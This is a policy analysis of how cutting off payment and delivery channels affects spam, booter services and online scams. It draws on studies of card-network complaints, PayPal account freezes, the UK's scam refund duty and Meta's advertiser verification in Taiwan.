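Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many programmes changed banks during that time, but the team found only one bank it had not seen before. They suggested that American card issuers blacklist the offending banks and refuse payments to them for certain goods. A few test purchases could keep the blacklist up to date faster than the shops could open new accounts. The approach looked promising, but nobody had yet put much pressure on the banks.

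### What happened when brand owners complained

Some brand owners tried to cut off payment by buying a fake version of their own product and reporting the shop to Visa or Mastercard. The card network would identify the shop's bank and tell it to act or risk a fine. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) compared about 170 of these complaints with their own test purchases from 25 pharmacy and 15 counterfeit-software programmes. Of the 676 orders they attempted over two years, 429 succeeded. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

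That did not necessarily close the shop. The table shows what happened the next time McCoy and colleagues tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use. (Percentages are rounded.)

| Type of shop | Accounts | Next payment used the same bank | Next payment used another bank | No later purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
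| Pharmacy, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints made pharmacies change banks, but these pharmacies were no more likely to stop taking orders than those that lost an account for another reason. Software shops were about twice as likely to stop. That figure rests on only 16 accounts, but sellers' own messages from the time support it. In late November 2011, one programme told its affiliates that it was closing until it could find a new bank. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and reported a week later that every programme had closed.

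Persistent complaints probably explain the difference between the software programmes and the pharmacies. A single software company had complained about all the programmes and then pursued each new account they opened, so any bank that accepted a programme could expect trouble. Complaints about pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies were more profitable and sophisticated.

The forum member was exaggerating, though. Two programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products while still selling other companies' software. A Latvian bank that some of the programmes used also got into serious trouble that November, so the complaints may not have been the only cause of the disruption. But its trouble would not explain why accounts at other banks disappeared soon after complaints.

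The surviving pharmacies adapted in ways that often reduced their sales. Some tried to screen out test buyers by phoning new customers or asking for identity documents. After one programme began requiring photo ID, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Others disguised what they were selling by using false category codes for payments. In 2010, close to 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct code, but by mid-2012 nearly 70% carried a false one, which exposed the shops' banks to large fines. Some programmes tried Western Union, bank transfers or Bitcoin instead of cards. McCoy and colleagues report that the software sellers had no success with such alternatives.

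All of this shows that the shops found it harder to take money, but McCoy and colleagues didn't measure whether people received less spam. A spammer whose software shop closed could have started advertising pills instead.

### PayPal and the sellers of attacks

A booter is a website that, for a monthly fee, lets customers flood someone else's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Booters earn much less than online pharmacies, and most couldn't afford the $25,000 to $50,000 that a dedicated card-payment account might cost, so they relied on PayPal. The booter Asylum Stresser received over 99% of its revenue through PayPal.

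In 2014, Karami, Park and McCoy (*Stress Testing the Booters*, 2015) tracked the PayPal accounts of 23 booters for about six weeks and then began reporting them. PayPal investigated and froze the accounts along with any money in them. After the reports started, the average lifespan of an account fell from about eight days to three or four, and the share of time that booters couldn't accept PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven booters closed, and at least one defunct booter blamed PayPal on its front page.

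Most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin. But many also kept opening PayPal accounts they could expect to lose, which suggests Bitcoin was a poor substitute. Lizard Stresser, a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, turned less than 2% of its registered users into paying customers, compared with 15% and 23% for two booters that took PayPal. Lizard Stresser had been in the news, so many people may have registered out of curiosity. Still, 42 of its 225 support requests mentioned wanting to pay by PayPal.

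Karami and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not rule out that some of the seven booters would have closed anyway. They also did not measure whether the number of attacks fell.

### Why takedowns wore off

Another approach is to disconnect the computers that spammers and booters use. This has often worked immediately and then worn off.

*Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009) reports that McColo, a Californian hosting company, housed the control servers for networks of hijacked computers that sent more than 75% of the world's spam. McColo's internet providers cut it off on 11 November 2008, and Spamhaus, an anti-spam organisation, saw attempted deliveries fall by about 60%.

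Many people would have noticed a smaller change in their inboxes, because much of the missing spam had been easy to block. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the shutdown, the provider rejected 900,000 emails because they were addressed to people who didn't exist. Afterwards it rejected about 50,000 such emails a day.

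Spam began to rise again two weeks after McColo went offline. By the second half of March 2009 it had reached its old level, according to Google figures reported by Hines (2009). The hijacked computers were still in place and could still receive instructions. When McColo briefly got back online through another provider, they started sending spam again within hours.

Booters recovered from takedowns as well. The FBI seized 15 of their websites in December 2018, but *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) found that attack traffic fell only temporarily. Police in several countries began a bigger campaign in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) found that the first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, the second had very little effect, and the overall effect lasted six weeks at most. Booters that came back under similar names lost 80–90% of their visitors,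 so a well-known web address was worth more to a booter than the dollar it cost. The number of attacks still recovered, presumably because customers went to other booters.

These studies don't show that payment interventions last longer than takedowns, because the takedown studies counted spam and attacks, while the payment studies counted bank accounts and shops. If Karami and colleagues had counted attacks, they might have found a recovery similar to those seen after takedowns. The better argument for acting on payment is that freezing an account takes money the offender has already earned, which seizing a server usually doesn't.

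### Do scams need a bank?

Cutting off payment may work less well against scammers, because these shops sold real products and scammers do not. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) pointed out that a good deal of spam didn't directly sell anything. Shops need to offer a convenient way to pay because customers can go elsewhere and some come back, but a scammer may need each victim to pay only once, by whatever method works.

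Some scams do rely on cards, so the objection is too broad. Fake antivirus programs, for example, warn people about infections that don't exist and charge to remove them. McCoy and colleagues cite research showing that the sellers used refunds to keep disputed payments below the level at which card networks would investigate. Mark's investment scam also asked for card details, and SkyMT collapsed soon after losing its payment provider. A scam that collects small sums from many strangers probably needs easy payment about as much as a pharmacy does.

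The objection is much stronger for long investment scams. A pill buyer who can't pay by card will probably try another shop, but someone who has trusted an "adviser" for weeks may be willing to open a cryptocurrency account, especially if the supposed investment is in cryptocurrency. The adviser can also talk them through it, which nobody did for Lizard Stresser's customers. A language model could now provide such help for next to nothing.

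Money mules, who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, also weaken the lesson. A mule account is more like a domain name than a pharmacy's merchant account, because it needs to last only long enough for a transfer or two and no bank is holding back 10% of six months' revenue. Closing one can save a victim's money if the bank acts in time, but the scammer can use another mule. Retail banks' duties to catch these transfers are therefore a separate question from whether a few banks serve the whole trade.

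Offenders who take payment in cryptocurrency still need to cash out. A scam compound has to pay staff and suppliers, and its owners presumably want to spend the profits. If only a few businesses can convert that much cryptocurrency, they could be the equivalent of the three banks.

### Huione and its replacements

Huione Group, a financial conglomerate in Phnom Penh, looked like such a business. It ran a payment company, a cryptocurrency exchange and an online marketplace for criminal services. In October 2025, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, banned American banks from holding accounts that would give Huione access to the US financial system (*Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group*, 2025).

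FinCEN's *Definition of Huione Group* (2026) describes how the group responded. Cambodia had revoked the payment company's licence by March 2025, and FinCEN first proposed the ban in May. H-Pay got a licence in June. By November its signs had replaced Huione Pay's at the headquarters and several branches, and a Huione hotline told a journalist to use H-Pay's app. One scam compound required payments inside it to go through H-Pay. Meanwhile, the messaging service Telegram reportedly banned the group's marketplace, which then directed its customers to another marketplace, Tudou Guarantee. Huione's marketplace had announced in December 2024 that it was buying a stake in Tudou.

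In December 2025, after the change of name, customers rushed to withdraw their money from H-Pay, and a notice on the headquarters door offered them a "deferred payment plan". Criminals who kept money there may have lost some of it or had to wait for it, much as the pharmacies lost the revenue their banks had held back. In June 2026, FinCEN proposed extending the ban to H-Pay and any other successor, which would mean it didn't have to start again each time the name changed.

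Other customers moved to Xinbi Guarantee, a competing Chinese-language marketplace with much the same services, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations*. Xinbi has processed more than $24 billion since about 2022. That total includes the years before the ban on Huione, so it doesn't measure how much business moved. But it does show that a large alternative already existed, whereas the spam shops had very few banks to choose from.

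Xinbi also prepared for disruption to its own business. Around June 2025, it began moving its merchants to a more private messaging app and launched its own payment wallet. The US responded in 2026 by sanctioning Xinbi and the developers of both apps, and by seizing some of Xinbi's infrastructure and wallets.

In the campaign against counterfeit software, Visa could threaten any bank that took on a banned shop, because all the shops' banks belonged to the same card networks. No single company seems to have similar power over marketplaces like Xinbi. US sanctions make it risky to deal with these marketplaces, but probably less so for companies that do little business with Americans.

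### Seizures and raids

Governments have also targeted the money scam operators have already made. On 14 October 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned 146 targets connected to Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate it accuses of running scam compounds. Britain acted at the same time. Asia Times reports that the US Justice Department also opened a forfeiture case over $15 billion in bitcoin already in US custody.

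These sums are far larger than the €1.2 million that European police seized from the cryptocurrency fraud network. The US Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* cites a government estimate that Americans lost at least $10 billion to scams based in Southeast Asia in 2024. The bitcoin was worth about one and a half times that amount. The sanctions also prompted other countries to seize property and freeze assets worth billions of dollars in total.

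If other operators now expect to lose their fortunes too, then k (the share of the takings an offender keeps) has fallen for many operators besides Prince Group. If they think Prince Group was unlucky or careless, not much has changed. The effect on revenue is still unclear because the $10 billion estimate is from before the sanctions, as is most of the period covered by the FBI's figures for 2025. A useful test would be whether losses to Southeast Asian scams fell in 2026 while losses to other scams did not.

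The effect of raids is even harder to judge. The Straits Times' *Cambodia scam centres persist despite crackdown, report says* (2026) reported that Amnesty International had identified 86 scam compounds in Cambodia in April 2026, up from 53 a year earlier, despite a long crackdown. There were signs that compounds were splitting into smaller operations, some in residential areas, so the number of sites could have risen even if the number of scammers had fallen.

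In August the government announced that it had wiped out large-scale scam operations. It had shut more than 700 compounds and was holding over 3,400 suspects for trial, according to CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026). The government's count is so much higher than Amnesty's that it probably includes much smaller sites. Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reported that groups tracking the compounds responded with both scepticism and guarded optimism. A month later, the government still hadn't published a full list of raided sites that outsiders could use to check whether any had reopened.

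In an earlier example, a crackdown in Myanmar in 2023 and 2024 shut most of the scam operations in Kokang, a northern region where Huione Pay had advertised a branch. This did not end the business in the country, since OpenAI was still banning accounts that belonged to a scam centre in Myanmar in 2025. Nobody has shown how many of the Kokang operators moved and how many gave up.

Smaller sites may be less efficient, and their operators may find it harder to hold trafficked workers captive, which would be a benefit even if scam victims lost just as much money. But a scam that uses AI for most of its conversations needs fewer workers and could fit into an apartment more easily. In that case, the people worth pursuing are those who own the businesses and control the money. By October 2026, Cambodia had arrested hardly any of the powerful people the US had linked to the scams, according to The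 Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026).

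## Have bank liability and payment checks reduced scam losses?

Requiring banks to refund scam victims probably reduced UK losses on the payments the rules cover. But total UK losses from authorised payment scams rose in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026.

### Why refunds change what banks do

A refund from a bank's own funds doesn't change the scammer's share (k), so refunds reduce scammers' income only if the cost leads banks to stop more payments or freeze more stolen money.

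Suppose a customer wants to send £1,000, and the bank thinks there is a 2% chance that the recipient is a scammer. Phoning the customer costs £4 and would stop half of such scams. If the bank never pays refunds, the call saves it nothing. If it must pay half of every refund, its expected loss is £10, and the call saves it £5, which is £1 more than the call costs. This is true whether or not AI wrote the messages that persuaded the customer to pay.

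The receiving bank often has better evidence, because it can see strangers paying into a new account and the money leaving soon afterwards. If it also owes half of every refund, a mule account that takes £100,000 from victims could cost it £50,000, which gives it a good reason to close suspicious accounts quickly and check new customers carefully. Customer checks may be getting harder. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), two companies that sell fraud detection warn that criminals use deepfakes when opening accounts.

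### The UK's refund duty

On 7 October 2024, the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) began requiring banks to refund victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams. It commissioned Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) to assess the policy. The victim's bank usually has to pay the refund within five business days, and the receiving bank covers half. Refunds are capped at £85,000 per claim.

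Banks can deduct up to £100 from a refund. They can also refuse a claim if the customer took too little care, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

The duty covers people, very small businesses and charities that pay by Faster Payments, the UK's system for near-instant transfers, or by CHAPS, which is mostly for large sums. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts.

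Many customers already had some protection. By 2022, a voluntary code covered about 90% of the relevant transactions. Signatories refunded 68% of the money their customers lost in 2023, compared with 17% at other firms (excluding TSB, which had its own refund guarantee). But receiving banks generally paid nothing. The duty therefore gave every firm a new reason to look for mule accounts, and gave firms outside the code a new reason to question their own customers' payments.

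Firms outside the code were also more likely to report major changes. One of them introduced machine-learning models, clearer warnings and a way to hold risky payments after its chief executive led a review of fraud controls. The firm called the duty "the main driver behind the investment" and said its losses were about half its forecast.

The PSR had also tried to embarrass the banks by publishing figures, from October 2023, on how much fraud the largest banking groups had and how much they refunded. Frontier Economics found that firms mainly used these figures to compare themselves with competitors, and found no clear sign that customers left the worst performers. Having to pay for fraud seems to have changed banks' behaviour more than the published figures did.

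### Two sets of figures

Frontier Economics collected monthly data from 23 payment firms. It compared April to December 2023 with the first year of the duty, leaving out the nine months in between, when firms knew it was coming and may have started to prepare. Adjusted for the summer peak in scams, the value of scam payments fell by 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell by 12%, from about 39,600 to 34,700 a month, but rose again in the spring and summer of 2025 as low-value scams became more common.

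UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives a much less encouraging account. The 2026 figures in the table come from Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

| Period | Losses | Cases | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £420.7 million | 154,614 | 42% |
| 2021 | £583.2 million | 195,996 | 44% |
| 2022 | £485.2 million | 207,372 | 59% |
| 2023 | £459.7 million | 232,427 | 62% |
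| 2024 | £484.0 million | 231,474 | 56% |
| 2025 | £576.4 million | 248,070 | 61% |
| January–June 2026 | £316 million | 138,345 | 65% |

Losses rose by 19% in 2025 and cases by 7%. In the first half of 2026, losses were 22% higher than a year earlier and cases 25% higher.

The disagreement arises mainly because Frontier Economics counts a scam when the victim pays, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the case. People can take a long time to realise that an investment was fake, and one set of 594 cases suggests an average delay of as much as 18 months. Many of the investment scams that UK Finance counted in 2025 therefore probably began before the duty did. Frontier Economics used only scams that victims reported within six months, so it can't tell whether those reported later became less common.

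Delays don't explain the whole difference. Without investment scams, UK Finance's total was about £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025, so it stayed flat rather than falling by a fifth. Part of the remaining difference arises because UK Finance includes payments abroad, which grew over this period.

Old cases are also a poor explanation for the rise in early 2026. About 69% of the cases were purchase scams, in which someone pays for goods that never arrive, and most buyers probably notice fairly soon. Claims that qualify for a refund seem to have been steadier. According to PSR (2026), banks closed about 58,400 of them in the first three months of 2026, 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. The growth may have been mostly in payments that the duty doesn't cover, but the PSR's data ends in March.

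A small number of expensive scams can also change the totals. Investment scams made up 6% of cases in 2025 but 38% of losses, with an average loss of nearly £15,000, compared with about £670 for purchase scams. CHAPS is a more extreme example, with fewer than 200 scam payments worth £17.6 million.

The first published figures may also change. *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), from the consumer group Which?, reported that the number of authorised payment scams fell by 20% in 2024, but UK Finance's latest report shows almost no change that year. UK Finance says it revises its data when firms correct their figures or send new information. The gap between the two figures is about as large as the effect people now credit to the duty.

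### Name checks, payment delays and earlier trends

In 2020, the UK's largest banking groups began using Confirmation of Payee, a system that compares the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. This can expose a scammer who poses as the customer's solicitor and claims that the solicitor's bank details have changed. It doesn't help when the customer enters the correct account name but is deceived about what the payment is for, such as a car that the account holder isn't really selling.

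Losses have changed roughly as this would predict. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else from scams in which the victim pays the intended person but has been deceived about what the payment is for. Redirection scams fell from over half of losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025, and the amount lost to them fell by at least a third. Losses to the second type grew by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

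This is good evidence that redirecting payments has become less profitable, but it doesn't show how much name checks contributed. UK Finance also credits the banks' other investments and better-informed customers. Scammers may have changed methods because social media made it easy to find people who wanted to invest.

Name checks probably don't explain much of the 21% fall that Frontier Economics found, because they already covered around 90% of transactions before 2023. But smaller firms joined in October 2023 and October 2024, and the refund duty also began in October 2024.

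Payment delays are harder to separate from the duty. Frontier Economics' presentation of its findings lists the legislation on delayed payments as outside the scope of the evaluation. But that legislation alone did not change banks' costs, and some firms introduced delays because the duty would otherwise require them to pay refunds. The delays are therefore partly how the duty works.

Banks were also questioning customers in person long before they had to refund them. Branch staff follow a scheme called the Banking Protocol, which sets out when to call the police. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. Staff raised the alarm, and officers arrested two men who had followed the customers there in a van. UK Finance estimates that the scheme prevented £58.8 million in losses in 2025.

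Losses were falling before the duty began, which is the strongest reason to doubt that the duty reduced them. Plenitude Consulting, summarising the PSR's data, puts losses at £145 million in the first half of 2024, 18% less than a year earlier. Some firms may have been preparing for the duty, since the PSR had published the final rules in December 2023, but an existing downward trend would produce the same figures.

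Frontier Economics could not use a control group because the duty applied to every firm at once, so it compared how much different firms improved. The firms with the most to lose from the duty, those that received the most fraud relative to their payments, generally improved most. The five with the highest rates reduced them by between 52% and 94%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the largest reduction was 23%, and some made no progress.

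This pattern suggests that the duty mattered, but firms with an unusually bad 2023 would tend to improve anyway, and firms with weak controls had more room to catch up. Random variation probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since the worst firms had started with 25 to 40 times as much incoming fraud as the best. The interviews strengthen the case that the duty contributed. Still, the duty could account for considerably less than the full 21% fall in scams.

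The duty's effect could also be larger. Frontier Economics argues that scams would probably have grown without the duty, because people make more payments online and AI helps scammers deceive them. BioCatch, one of the companies behind the foreword to UK Finance's report, recorded 62% more scam attempts at nine UK financial institutions in 2025. If attempts grew that much across the market, keeping losses level would have been an achievement. But BioCatch has an interest in describing a growing threat, and banks that look harder for scam attempts will find more of them.

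### Scams that moved outside the rules

Scammers can avoid the duty by getting victims to send money abroad. Frontier Economics estimates that people in the UK lost £21 million to such scams in 2023 and £60 million in 2025. These losses had been fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, so displacement is a plausible explanation for the rise. If the duty caused the whole £39 million increase, it would offset more than half of the £73 million fall in losses to domestic scams.

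Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are less clear evidence of displacement. Scam losses through these exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025, but they had been growing since the second quarter of 2023, and cryptocurrency was also becoming more popular. Many of these payments also appear in the data behind the 21% fall, so subtracting the whole increase from that fall would count some of the money twice. Which? (2026) adds that scams using transfers within the same bank have risen sharply and the mandatory scheme doesn't cover those either.

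There is little sign that scam losses shifted to card fraud. Card fraud losses rose by £41 million in 2024, mostly before the duty began, and by only about £2 million in 2025. But the number of cases grew by 11% in 2025, as criminals took smaller amounts from more cards.

Displacement also makes it hard to find a fair comparison. Comparing domestic payments, which the duty covers, with international ones, which it doesn't, would overstate the duty's effect if scammers switched from the first to the second. Each £1 they moved would lower domestic losses by £1 and raise international losses by £1, widening the gap by £2. The duty would therefore look more successful if it moved losses than if it prevented them.

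Scammers still keep most of the money once a payment has gone through. Sending banks recovered 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund, so k, the share scammers keep, was about 0.84 before laundering costs. The hypothetical AI-run scam breaks even when k is 0.12. The refund duty therefore has to work mainly by stopping payments before they leave, or by making it harder to open and keep a mule account.

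### Is the duty worth its cost?

The duty helped victims even where it did not reduce scammers' takings. The share of losses that banks refunded rose from 54% to 65%, an increase that Frontier Economics values at £39 million a year. Customers also avoided £34 million of losses that banks would not have refunded under the old arrangements. Refunds did not cost the industry more overall, because banks paid a larger share of a smaller total.

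Fraud prevention and administration cost an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

That result depends on what else one counts. Frontier Economics estimates that including scams people hadn't yet reported could add £18 million to the benefit. Attributing the whole increase in payments abroad to the duty would subtract £39 million. Together, these changes put the result between a net cost of £4 million and a net benefit of £8 million, so the financial costs and benefits are close to even. Frontier Economics still thinks the duty was probably worthwhile, because scams might otherwise have grown and because victims suffer distress that a refund doesn't remove.

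The share of losses refunded also varied widely between firms, from 21% at one to 94% at another, although some of the difference comes from how firms keep records. For most firms, the cost of refunds fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue, but for one it rose by 2.6%. A small firm facing such an increase might reasonably stop serving riskier customers, many of whom would be honest.

### Australia and Singapore

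Australia began coordinated efforts to disrupt scams in 2023 and later passed the Scams Prevention Framework, which places duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms. Unlike the UK's scheme, this approach does not start with automatic bank refunds.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework can make banks and phone companies pay for some phishing losses. It applies when the criminal makes the payment, so it doesn't cover authorised payment scams. For these, Singapore's police can restrict the bank account of someone who is about to send money to a scammer. This can protect a person who ignores every warning, which a UK bank's phone call may not, but it is a much greater intrusion than a call if the police are wrong.

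National loss totals are weak evidence for choosing between these designs, because countries count scams differently and changed several policies at around the same time. Even within the UK, two reasonable ways of counting gave opposite trends. A better test would track losses from one type of scam before and after each measure, dating each loss by when the payment was made and including money sent abroad.

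### Do refunds make customers careless?

So far there is little sign that people take less care because they expect a refund, a problem economists call moral hazard. The PSR reports that banks rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in early 2026.

However, rejections are a poor measure of how careful customers are. Banks told Frontier Economics that they found it difficult to reject a claim on these grounds even when they thought the customer had been careless. One firm rejected claims on these grounds in more than 25% of cases, while others never did. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) includes possible new guidance on this, with a consultation in December 2026 and a decision in May 2027.

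In a January 2025 survey, only 24% of consumers had heard of the duty to refund victims, and people can't rely on a refund they don't know exists. The lack of carelessness in the first year is therefore weak evidence of how careful people would be if nearly everyone knew about it.

Moral hazard also seems more likely in some scams than others. Someone who has spent weeks talking to a trusted "adviser" thinks the investment is real, so the prospect of a refund probably doesn't affect the decision, but a buyer who sees a suspiciously cheap phone might take the risk if the bank will cover the loss. If refunds encouraged such gambles, purchase scams should have grown faster once banks refunded more of them. Victims got back 78% of these losses in 2025, up from 62% in 2024, but the number of cases grew by only 5%, compared with 7% in 2024 and 34% in 2023. The first half of 2026 looks worse, with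 roughly 95,000 cases, so this evidence may need revisiting.

A customer could also invent a scam to collect a refund. Banks rejected only 0.5% of claims by value for this reason, though a few suspect there are more false claims than they can prove. PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026) reports a survey in which false claims made up 4.5% of fraud dollars, about twice the share a year earlier. Because that survey doesn't measure the UK scheme, it isn't evidence that the duty has caused false claims, but it is a reason to keep watching for them.

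### Honest payments

The hardest harm to measure is the disruption to customers making genuine payments. During the first year of the duty, scams made up about £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments. If a bank's check caught all of the scam money but also wrongly flagged 1% of the genuine money, it would hold up about £86 of genuine money for every £1 of scam money.

A filter on an AI model can also block honest requests, but a bank has the advantage of seeing the amount, the recipient and the customer's usual habits, and it can release a payment after a phone call. Frontier Economics found that banks applied the extra checks mainly to riskier payments, such as those abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, and that use of Faster Payments kept growing.

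A delay can matter a lot to someone who is buying a house or paying staff. Before the reimbursement duty began, the PSR estimated that delays and extra checks would cost consumers £6 million to £25 million a year. Frontier Economics did not estimate this cost. If the PSR's estimate were included, Frontier's more cautious calculation would range from a net cost of £29 million to a net benefit of £2 million. Stricter checks would stop more scams, but making banks liable for fraud and not for delays could lead them to hold up too many payments, because they don't bear all the harm that delays cause honest customers.

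## Does checking advertisers and callers cut scams or move them?

A bank that checks a payment steps in after the scammer has persuaded someone to pay. Delivery controls, such as checks on advertisers and callers, can act earlier. They also matter more as scam content becomes easier to produce, because an offender with unlimited AI-written messages still needs advertisements, accounts or phone numbers to reach people.

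Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter, tested this in 2025 by advertising a fake investment on Facebook and Instagram. His account is collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Making the ad took almost no effort, since Meta's software offered him ten AI-generated variants, some more enticing than his original. To get it shown, he paid three resellers up to $30 each for access to advertising accounts, plus a commission, and planned to buy about $300 worth of ads. More than three dozen people got in touch, at roughly $8 or less each in planned ad spending, and he told them he was a reporter. In Squire's simulation, a whole AI-run scam conversation cost 1.5 cents, so finding a target can cost hundreds of times as much as talking to one.

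Advertising accounts are scarce only if the platform makes them hard to get. For most ads on Meta, a buyer needs just a user account, which takes an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth, so a banned advertiser can sign up again.

Advertiser verification makes buyers prove who they are before their ads run, so a scammer needs another identity after each ban. Suppose an account shows $300 worth of ads before Meta bans it. If a replacement costs $1, the ban hardly matters. If it takes a borrowed identity that costs $300, the price of reaching people doubles. (These figures are invented.)

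### What scam ads earn the platform

Ad platforms are best placed to check advertisers, but they also earn money from the advertisers they should reject. In late 2024, Meta staff projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. They also estimated that users saw 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud each day, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

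Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and told Reuters that it included many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. The estimate is therefore probably too high, by an unknown amount.

Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud. If banning were the only option, that threshold would make sense when wrongly banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as letting a scammer continue (0.95 divided by 0.05). Victims would probably disagree with that weighting, since an honest advertiser loses some sales while a victim can lose their savings. Meta loses revenue when it bans either kind of advertiser, and unlike a UK bank, it usually owes the victim nothing.

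Below the threshold, Meta charges suspected scammers more for their ads. In the profit formula, this raises c, the cost per message, so the least profitable scams should drop out. Stone said scam reports fell in tests and advertising revenue fell slightly. Still, Meta earns more from each scam ad that remains.

Meta may also have limited how much revenue it would give up. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue in the first half of the year, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection and not a hard limit.

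Meta's experience with Chinese advertisers suggests that effort makes a large difference. Chinese companies can't advertise to people in China on Meta's platforms, but they spend heavily on reaching people elsewhere. In the second half of 2024, a special team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue from these companies. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back to about 16%, much as spam returned after McColo went offline. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

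Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers it would have to turn away. At 2024 revenue, that loss would be almost $8 billion a year. But verification is feasible for a large company, since Google said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta staff thought they could introduce it in any country within six weeks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company decided to do so only where lawmakers required it (republished by Carrier Management, 2025). Meta spokesperson Andy Stone denied that the company tries to stall or weaken regulation.

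### Taiwan makes verification compulsory

After a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, Taiwan passed a law in 2023 ordering platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Regulators were unhappy with Meta's response, and in 2024 they extended the requirement to all advertisers.

Meta staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 in Taiwan for every unverified scam ad. They calculated that the fines could exceed Meta's profits there, so leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply. Before then, about 18% of its advertising business in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, had come from ads that broke at least one of its rules on deceptive ads or banned products.

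The results look very different depending on who measured them and what they counted.

| What changed | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment scam ads in Taiwan, over about a year | −96% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Ads impersonating someone in Taiwan, over about a year | −94% | Ministry of Digital Affairs |
| Scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore, soon after verification | Up to −29% | Meta |

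The ministry's figures cover two types of ad and reflect the combined effect of everything Taiwan did about them. Besides verification, Taiwan built an AI system to scan ads on Meta's platforms, opened a website where people could report scams, and set up partnerships with companies. Meta's figure is a better guide to what verification achieved by itself, at least at first. Verification might become more effective over time, as scammers run out of identities to use, or less effective, as they learn to pass the checks.

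A count of visible scam ads can also fall for reasons largely unrelated to how many people see them. In 2024, Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its performance by searching the Ad Library, its public database of ads. Staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious results. Soon they could go four days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not make advertiser verification compulsory.

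These deletions did some good because they also removed the ads from Facebook and Instagram. But they removed the ads regulators were most likely to find, so the search results are a poor sample of the rest. Meta should find it harder to clean up the results of Taiwan's own scanner this way if it can't predict what the scanner looks for.

### Where the blocked ads went

Meta lets an advertiser target several countries in one campaign. Suppose a scammer's $10,000 budget is split evenly between Taiwan and four other countries. If Taiwan blocks the ads, Meta's software automatically moves the money to the other four, which each get $2,500 worth of ads instead of $2,000.

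Meta saw this displacement in its experiments. A staff document from March 2025 said revenue from ads blocked in Taiwan was "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries" and that the harm would move too. Another analysis warned that if only one country required verification, scammers would shift to others.

Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, though apparently not all of it. So verification probably prevented some scam ads and moved others, but Reuters doesn't report the proportions. Nobody seems to have measured how victims' losses changed in the countries that received the extra ads. That would be hard, because Taiwan has only 23 million people and the ads moved from there would be spread thinly across much larger markets.

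Rerouting also makes verification look more effective than it is in comparisons between Taiwan and other countries, much as payments abroad distort comparisons in the UK. But Meta itself does the rerouting, so it could prevent some of it, for example by holding back an entire campaign until the advertiser passes the check in every country that requires one. Scammers could respond by leaving Taiwan out of their campaigns.

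Requiring verification protects a country's own residents, so displacement isn't a good reason for a country to do nothing. Countries that don't require it may receive more scam ads, which gives them a reason to follow. In briefing notes for Zuckerberg, Meta staff warned that regulators in the newly affected markets were likely to crack down too. If every country required verification, scammers who couldn't pass it couldn't advertise anywhere on Meta.

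Scammers blocked from buying ads could still use free posts and messages, which advertiser verification does not address. Meta estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, including fake dating profiles and Marketplace listings, compared with 15 billion scam ads.

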